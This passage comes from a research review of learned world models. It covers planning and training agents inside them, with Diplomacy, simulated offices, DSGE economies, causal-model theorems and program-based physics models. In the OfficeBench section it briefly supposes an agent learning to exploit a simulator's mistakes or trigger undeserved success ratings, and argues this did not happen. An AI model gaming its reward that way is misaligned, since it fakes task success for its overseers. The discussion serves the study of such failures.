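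These scores somewhat understate the models' accuracy, because one misplaced unit out of dozens makes the whole board count as wrong. Even DipNet, a network trained on far more human games to imitate how people play, produced the exact board only 24.7% of the time when it supplied the missing orders and a game engine applied the rules. Much of what the language models missed probably can't be predicted from the board alone.

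In Polymarket, the models predicted whether the price would rise, fall or stay the same over the next hour. Qwen3-8B was right 65.5% of the time when given every trader's orders and 60.2% when given only the agent's. The loss is smaller partly because many of the test cases begin with a large order by the agent, which may move the price by itself. For Qwen3-1.7B, including the other traders' orders raised accuracy by about one percentage point in those cases and by 22 points when the agent did nothing.

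### Trying out orders that nobody gave

A planner needs to know what would happen if the agent gave different orders. Ni and colleagues write the prediction from the agent's action aᵢ alone as

P(o' | h, aᵢ) = Σ P(a₋ᵢ | h, aᵢ) P(o' | h, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

where h is the history, o' the next observation, and the sum runs over the other players' possible actions a₋ᵢ. The second factor comes from the rules of the game, and the first describes how the others act.

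The first factor depends on aᵢ, even though Diplomacy players can't see each other's orders before they take effect. This dependence is correct for predicting the log, because a human player's order may reflect an alliance or a grudge from earlier in the game, which makes it evidence about what the neighbors are about to do. But when a planner tries out an order, that order is not evidence about the neighbors' actions, so the factor should be P(a₋ᵢ | h). Using the fitted factor for planning is the mistake that Ortega and colleagues describe.

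One of Ni and colleagues' tests would be affected by this mistake. They replaced the agent's orders, kept everyone else's the same, and ran both versions through the game engine. When the change made no difference to the next board, Qwen3-8B still predicted one in 59.6% of cases if it had only the agent's orders, and in 29.4% if it had everyone's. So about half of these errors disappeared once the model no longer had to guess what the other players would do. Some of them may have come from reading the agent's new orders as a clue about the other players, but the test can't distinguish this from inconsistent guessing.

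Errors also accumulate much faster when the model doesn't receive the other players' orders. Ni and colleagues fed Qwen3-8B its own predicted boards for five steps and then scored the result unit by unit. The model scored 94.1 out of 100 when it received everyone's orders at each step and 55.4 when it received only the agent's. When it was given the true board at each step, it scored 97.9 with everyone's orders and 86.5 with only the agent's.

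### Plans that win only inside the model

Ni and colleagues then tested whether plans made inside the models work in the real game. An agent played ten phases against six opponents and succeeded if it finished with at least as many supply centers as it had at the start. DipNet chose the orders for the agent and for all the opponents. The agent succeeded in 65.0% of 500 games played directly in the engine. It also played the games inside each language model, and Ni and colleagues replayed the resulting orders in the engine:

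| Model, and the orders it received | Success inside the model | Success when replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, all players' | 55.8% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, only the agent's | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol, all players' | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| GPT-6-Sol, only the agent's | 83.6% | 39.8% |

DipNet always gave its top-rated order in these games, so a perfect model would have reproduced each game exactly and scored 65.0% in both columns. When the models had to predict the opponents' moves, the agent's apparent chances roughly doubled, possibly because each model predicts only the single most likely board. Even when some attack on the agent is quite likely, each particular attack may be unlikely, so the model leaves it out.

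The agent did not choose these plans because a model rated them highly, so the overestimate isn't a selection effect. In another experiment, which did add selection, the agent drew several sets of orders from DipNet in each movement phase, had a model predict the next board for each, and played the set with the best prediction. When the model was given the opponents' orders, the agent captured more centers as the number of candidates grew. With ten candidates, a Qwen3-1.7B trained on 320,000 examples was almost as useful as the game engine. When the same model was given only the agent's orders, the optimizer's curse appeared: the predicted gain kept rising as the number of candidates went up to 32, but the real gain did not.

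The opponents in these experiments don't adapt. DipNet responds to the board by a fixed rule and would play the same way against any agent, so the results show the harm from predicting other players badly, not from changing how they play. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to people or to programs that learn. The predictions would probably be worse against human opponents who noticed the agent's habits.

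### Imagined games as training data

The same models did much better as a source of training data. Ni and colleagues trained a small language model to copy the agent's orders from successful games. Some of these games took place in the engine, and others inside the Qwen3-1.7B trained on 320,000 examples, which imagined all the opponents. They tested each resulting policy in the engine from 200 starting positions:

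| Training games | Success |
|---|---|
| 1,000 real | 47.5% |
| 1,000 imagined | 43.0% |
| 2,000 real | 54.0% |
| 1,000 real and 1,000 imagined | 53.5% |
| 2,000 imagined | 47.5% |

The policies trained on 1,000 real and 1,000 imagined games differed by nine test games out of 200, which could easily be chance. Adding imagined games to real ones helped almost as much as adding more real ones. But imagined games can't replace real ones entirely, since a policy trained on 2,000 imagined games was weaker than one trained on 2,000 real games.

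The two experiments use the model for different things, so this result need not contradict the failed plans. DipNet chose the agent's orders in the imagined games too, and the new policy learned to copy those orders. The language model only supplied the boards and determined which games counted as successes. It counted too many, passing 72.5% of the games when the engine passed 62.9%. But a good order on a plausible board is still worth copying, even if the model mispredicts what happens next. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model is safe to optimize against.

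Li, Wang and colleagues similarly found that, in SciWorld, training an agent on 1,000 successful sessions from their world model worked as well as training it on 1,000 real ones.

Learning to predict can also prepare a model to act. In Ni and colleagues' test, a policy that started from the Diplomacy world model (trained on 320,000 examples) and then learned from 1,000 real games succeeded 59.5% of the time, compared with 47.5% for one that started from the ordinary pretrained model. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), the agent generates its own training data by attempting tasks in the real environment, and is then rewarded for predicting what followed each of its actions. A prediction earns the reward if it is close in meaning to the real response, even if the wording differs.

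In ALFWorld, this training alone raised the agent's success rate from 13.0% to 32.6%, without any reward for completing tasks. With ordinary reinforcement learning added, the agent reached 87.9%, compared with 81.0% for reinforcement learning alone. Training on the same data to reproduce the exact words of each response lowered the success rate to 2.8%. Because the agent learns from real responses rather than imagined ones, it avoids most of the dangers of planning inside a model.

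### Agents trained in a simulated office

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) goes further and removes the real environment from reinforcement learning. In its method, Simia-RL, OpenAI's o4-mini simulates the environment. The model's prompt describes the available tools and their reply format, and includes one sample session and the current session so far. The model writes a reply to each action and, at the end, judges whether the agent succeeded.

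They tested the method on OfficeBench, a set of tasks that involve documents, spreadsheets, calendars and email. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model first learned from simulated sessions. It then practised tasks that use a single application, either with o4-mini or in the real software. The final test used the real software and harder tasks:

| Training | Tasks with two applications | Tasks with three applications |
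|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Reinforcement learning in the real software | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with o4-mini as the environment | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The agent's improvement in the real software is evidence that training inside a language model can work, because an agent that had only learned to exploit o4-mini's mistakes, or to trigger undeserved success ratings from it, would not have improved there. The lead over real training is less certain. The scores fit a test of about 50 tasks of each kind, so the lead amounts to two or three tasks per column. On a second benchmark, τ²-Bench, training with o4-mini brought only a slight improvement, and Li, Inan and colleagues did not compare it with real training.

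They attribute the lead to o4-mini giving better feedback than the software. In the case they describe, the real program returned a short, fixed error message, while o4-mini's message identified an overlap between a proposed meeting and a lunch break. If this is right, the simulated office was better for training partly because it did not accurately copy the real one.

Accuracy matters more when a task depends on a long series of changes. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven language models the complete state of a simulated software system, one command, and the code that carries it out. The models had to predict the system's reply and its new state. They got the state right almost every time when the command changed nothing, but when it changed something, they got the whole new state right in only 10% to 23% of cases.

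The replies were often correct even when the state was wrong. For commands that changed something, GLM-5 predicted the exact reply 82% of the time but the exact new state only 21% of the time. An agent training in such a simulator would read that its booking had gone through, and could not tell from the reply that the simulated records no longer matched what the real system would hold.

This test is strict, since some of the changes were timestamps, which no model could predict without running the code. The main results also come from models that answered without reasoning first, whereas o4-mini is a reasoning model. Liu and colleagues trained a much smaller model for this task. It predicted the correct state in 45.3% of all cases, slightly more than the best of the seven (42.3%), but it too almost always failed when a command changed five or more things at once.

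## Building in structure that survives a change of policy

Lucas's followers responded to his critique by modelling the parts of an economy that they expected a new policy not to change, such as preferences and technology, and deriving people's behavior from them. Builders of learned world models can use the same approach, either by training on data from such a model or by writing some of the environment's rules by hand.

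### Training data from a model of the whole economy

The modern form of the remedy is the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. As *Economic World Model* (2026) explains, a DSGE model derives the path of a whole economy from households and firms that plan ahead, limits on resources, and prices that clear every market. Random shocks hit the economy in every period, and people's expectations match the model's predictions. If the government adopts a new policy rule, the economist solves the model again to find how everyone would behave under it.

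In *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (July 2026), Wenli Xu tested how much a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model helps a learned world model. The basic economy has 11 variables, including output, consumption and capital, and is subject to shocks to productivity and government spending. The policy change raises average government spending from about a fifth of output to about a quarter. It also makes departures from that average last longer, with 97% of any departure carrying over into the next quarter, up from 90%.

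Xu trained five kinds of predictor on 5,000 quarters simulated under the old rule. Each predictor receives the current state and the next quarter's shocks, so a perfect one would make almost no error. On fresh data from the old rule, errors ranged from 0.004 to 0.08, scaled to each variable's usual variation. Xu then tested the predictors on 1,000 quarters under the new rule and on another 1,000 with shocks five times the usual size. Xu also repeated the training with 5,000 quarters that the DSGE model generated with a range of shock sizes and under four other policy rules.

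| Predictor | New rule, trained on old rule | New rule, trained on varied data | Large shocks, trained on old rule | Large shocks, trained on varied data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Plain neural network | 1.18 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| LSTM | 2.78 | 0.11 | 3.44 | 1.40 |
| Transformer | 2.91 | 0.30 | 3.82 | 1.50 |
| NextLat | 2.39 | 0.28 | 3.31 | 2.00 |

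The last three predictors take the past eight quarters as input and most resemble current world models. NextLat is a Transformer that also learns to predict its own next internal state. Training on the same amount of more varied data cut the Transformer's error under the new rule from 2.91 to 0.30. Linear regression had the lowest error under the new rule with either kind of training. For large shocks, the varied data helped only the last three predictors.

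How much training on varied data helped under a new policy depended on where the policy took the economy. In three other economies, the new policy was a more generous unemployment benefit, a carbon tax, or a lower cost of starting a firm, and each moved the economy to unfamiliar states. The Transformer's errors in those states were 4.2, 6.9 and 15.1 after training on the old policy, and about 0.3 or less after training on varied data.

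In three more economies, the new rule kept the economy near states it already visited. One rule, for example, made the central bank react more strongly to inflation. The predictors trained on the old rule had errors of only 0.16 to 0.28, so there was little error to reduce. Varied data still helped the two simplest predictors, but in one economy it made no difference to the Transformer. In a European Central Bank model with 230 variables, varied data raised the Transformer's error from 0.16 to 0.25. Xu suggests that the networks were too small to learn so much variety.

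Unfamiliar states may not be the whole explanation, though. In the economy with cheaper firm entry, linear regression had an error of 0.19 after large shocks but 18.9 under the new rule. A lower entry cost changes the relations between the variables, as Lucas would expect, but it also produces combinations of values that never occurred before, so these results don't show how much each effect contributed to the error.

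### Structure that did not help

Xu also tried using the theory directly, without generating any new data. Economists often linearise a DSGE model, replacing its curves with straight lines that fit well near the economy's usual resting point. The linearised model had the true parameters, but its error after large shocks was 0.80, compared with 0.37 for the plain network and 0.25 for the linear regression. Knowing the right parameters helps little if the approximation fails in the region where the planner uses it.

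Xu also tried penalising the plain network during training whenever its predictions broke the equations that hold within a single quarter of the model, such as the rule that output equals the sum of consumption, investment and government spending. This didn't help either. The network already obeyed these equations on familiar data, and these equations don't determine how people weigh the present against the future, which drives much of their behaviour outside that data.

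### A test in which the theory is true

The fall from 2.91 to 0.30 came under conditions that no government has. One of the four policy rules in the varied data was the rule Xu used in the test, and the same DSGE model generated both datasets. So the Transformer had already trained on 500 quarters of the new policy from a perfect simulator. Accurate data on that policy from any other source would presumably have helped about as much. The experiment is good evidence that coverage is valuable, but it doesn't show whether a partly mistaken theory helps.

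Xu acknowledges most of this and proposes two further tests. One would leave the tested rule out of the training data. The other would widen the training data without using economic theory, to find out whether the theory helps beyond making the data more varied.

The argument for using theory is that if people adapt to the policy rule, as Lucas argued, records made under the old rule don't show what they would do under a new one. A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model can generate data for the new rule because it includes a theory of how people decide.

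If that theory is wrong, the simulated data will be wrong where nobody can check it. Suppose the courier company trains its planner on simulated motorists who push in only when vans give way more than 90% of the time, while the true threshold is 80%. The planner could choose to give way 89% of the time and expect an average delay of 0.33 seconds per meeting. But real motorists would all push in, and the average delay would be almost 17 seconds. Every test on simulated data would have supported the plan. Estrella and Fuhrer found that some forward-looking models were less stable than simple equations, which suggests that this is a real danger in economics.

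### Solving the model where the economy rarely goes

Large DSGE models are hard to solve, so economists increasingly use neural networks to solve them. They usually train a network to represent people's decisions, simulate the economy with it, and adjust it until the model's equilibrium conditions hold at the states the simulation visits. Schaab and Scheidegger (2026) point out in *Equilibrium World Models* that such a solution can be self-confirming, because it may be accurate along its own simulated path but wrong after a rare disaster.

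One remedy is to enforce the same conditions at many more states, including rare and hypothetical ones generated by the model's own laws. In a small growth economy that occasionally suffers a collapse in productivity and whose owners can't turn machines back into consumer goods, this cut errors in the disaster region by about a factor of ten. The full method also uses a learned shortcut for computing expectations, but a version without it achieved nearly all of this gain, so the improvement came mostly from the wider coverage. In a model with several countries, the new method reached a verified solution from nearly all of its starting points, while the usual method reached none.

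In an Equilibrium World Model, the economist supplies the law for how the economy moves from one state to the next, and the networks learn only how people would behave under it. The final check tests whether the equations hold at states left out of training. This tests the solution, but not whether the equations describe a real economy. Xu's predictors, by contrast, had to learn from examples how the economy moves.

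One of Schaab and Scheidegger's cases, also relevant to planner design, is an economy in which people can pay for protection that makes a disaster less likely. A shortcut that estimates the future from the current state alone holds protection fixed at the amount people already buy, so it leaves out the benefit of buying more. It led to a solution with no protection. When the estimate depended on the action as well as the state, the solver recovered the right amount.

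### What an agent must know to cope with change

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves, under some strong assumptions, that an agent can't do well under changed conditions without having learned causal structure. Their causal model lists each variable's direct causes and gives the probability of each of its values given those causes. An intervention changes how one variable gets its value without changing how the others get theirs.

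The proof works by inferring what an agent must know from its choices. Suppose a planner can't see ice but always makes the best choice for whatever conditions the city announces. The city says it will grit the roads, which keeps them dry, on some share of days, chosen at random. With the success rates from the earlier example, the fast route is better than the slow one as long as the chance of ice is below 23%. If the planner switches to the fast route once the city grits more than 54% of days, we can infer that ice forms on half of the ungritted days, because 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.23.

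With enough interventions of this kind, one can reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the agent's goal. If the agent performs slightly below the optimum, the reconstruction has errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to find a good policy after any such intervention.

The theorem requires the agent to do well after interventions on every variable in the environment, and after random mixtures of them. The agent knows which intervention has taken place. This makes the result stronger, since an agent that had to infer the change would need at least as much knowledge. The theorem also excludes some finely balanced environments in which a variable matters to the outcome but never to the best choice.

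A more serious restriction is that the result assumes the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. Choosing a route meets this condition because the choice doesn't change the ice, but most planning problems don't meet it. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to those problems, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved a version for agents whose actions change their environment.

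Neither result provides a way to obtain the causal model. If the log omits the ice, no training method can recover the missing knowledge from the log alone, so by the theorem no agent trained on it can be reliably robust. Some planners start with a causal model. The one in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) treats each possible change as an intervention on that model, and updates its beliefs about the state and about which change has occurred.

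Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that faces new goals in an unchanged environment. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as fetching a part, fitting it and testing the machine. Suppose the agent's chance of success is never more than a fraction δ below the best possible. Then its policy determines every transition probability P to within

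√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

At δ = 0.1, the error bound for a transition probability of 0.5 is 0.24 with goals of 11 steps and about 0.07 with goals of 101 steps. The guarantee is weak for rare events. With 101 steps, the bound for a transition probability of 0.001 is 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about that transition. An agent that pursues only immediate goals need not know any of the transition probabilities.

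In a test on one randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error of a simplified method for extracting the model fell as the agents learned to reach longer goals. This happened even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption.

MuZero's model performs poorly on unfamiliar policies, but that does not contradict this theorem, because MuZero pursues a single goal in each game. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state and that the transition probabilities never change. Hidden ice violates the first assumption, and the second fails when motorists learn how the vans drive.

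### Familiar parts in new combinations

Networks trained on expert recordings often fail to learn dynamics that carry over to a new goal. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight variants of common robot tasks. In one of the original tasks, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target, so in the recordings the agent moves toward the block whenever the two are far apart. A network can fit such data well while ignoring the action and averaging over the expert's habits, as the pneumonia model averaged over the hospitals' decisions. The new goal was to stay away from the block, and the model trained on pushing failed. Each position and each movement was familiar by itself, and only the combinations were rare in the training data.

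Models of several different designs had similar trouble with the other variants. Giving the models the objects' exact positions instead of camera images didn't solve the problem, so they had failed to learn the dynamics, not just to interpret the images.

### World models written as programs

A rule such as "pressing left moves the player two pixels left" holds whatever the player is trying to do. Several recent systems therefore use a language model to write the world model as a computer program. *Schema* (2026) notes that people can also inspect and revise a program.

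Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, used hundreds of small programs, each describing one regularity in an Atari game. Every program pᵢ gives a probability for each possible next observation o', and the system combines them as

p(o') ∝ Π pᵢ(o')^wᵢ

The weights wᵢ are fitted to the data, and programs with very low weights are removed. For the game Montezuma's Revenge, the language model worked from a recording of less than a minute in which the player never earned a reward. A planner using the resulting model collected the first key in 5 of 9 attempts, and succeeded in 4 of 9 on a rearranged level with more enemies and ladders. A standard method without a model earned no reward on either level in 20 million steps.

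The programs were only part of the reason that a policy quite unlike the recorded one worked. The system also revised its model during up to 3,000 steps of play, and it relied on an object detector that the researchers had to adjust by hand for each game. Its predictions of the objects' attributes were still less accurate outside the recording, falling from 93% correct to 76% on frames from random play. In Pong it lost by about 12 points on average.

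The planner's success depended on more than prediction accuracy. The researchers had added constraints that rule out physically impossible scenes. Without these constraints, the share of frames predicted exactly hardly changed, but the planner succeeded in only 2 of 9 attempts on each level.

A world model written as a program accumulates no error if the program is exactly right. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), planning with programs that had passed a check before use worked as well as planning with the true environment, while planning with an inaccurate model was worse than having no model. However, the 7-billion-parameter language model that wrote the programs failed once more than about eight rules interacted. Larger language models can probably handle more interacting rules.

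Robots are harder, because the program needs the right kind of physics as well as the right numbers. Bai and Xiong (2026), in *VisualPatchWorld*, describe a method that first runs short experiments to choose among a few hand-written forms, such as a block that stops when the pushing stops and a block that keeps sliding. It then fits the constants to expert recordings. On four tasks with new starting points and goals, planning with the programs succeeded 69.0% of the time, 23.5 points more than with the best earlier method that writes programs. The neural model LeWM provides a reference:

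| Task | Planning with the program | Planning with LeWM |
|---|---|---|
| Moving between two rooms | 96% | 87% |
| Grasping and moving a cube | 86% | 74% |
| Reaching with an arm | 72% | 86% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 22% | 96% |

The program's 96% is calculated from the reported average and the other three scores. The two kinds of model had different information, since LeWM learns from images and the program is fitted to exact positions. The program did well where its simple physics was nearly right and badly where the motion depended on the details of contact. Rechecking the most promising 30% of plans with a true physics engine closed most of the gap in pushing, which suggests that the planner was choosing plans that the program scored too highly.

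These new goals were all only 25 steps ahead, within the same tasks as the recordings. A goal that required keeping away from the block, as in Nam and colleagues' test, would better show whether the program's rules hold under a different policy.

### Known equations and learned forces

Engineers can also fix the laws of motion and let a network learn the rest, but the fixed part may again be too simple. *PIN-WM* (2025), which builds physics into a model of pushed objects, notes that a two-dimensional physics engine can't capture how real objects move in three dimensions.

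Correct laws may not be enough either. Vytla, Kalavakolanu and colleagues (*Dreaming Falcon*, 2025) trained a network to predict the forces and torques on a simulated four-rotor drone, then used the standard equations of motion to calculate where it would go. They compared this model with a network that predicts the next state directly. Most of the training data came from hovering or steady flight, with small rapid movements added.

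On flights like those in the training data, both models stayed fairly accurate for 128 steps. The plain network predicted position better, with a typical error of 5 centimetres compared with 21, while the physics-based one better predicted how the drone tilted and turned. When the drone switched from hovering to forward flight, both models' predictions quickly diverged from its actual motion, and neither model was good enough to train a policy.

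Vytla and colleagues expected the equations of motion to prevent this. They suspect that the data contained too few transitions between kinds of flight. The equations are valid for any flight path, but they only convert forces into motion. The network still had to learn the forces from flights that rarely included such transitions.
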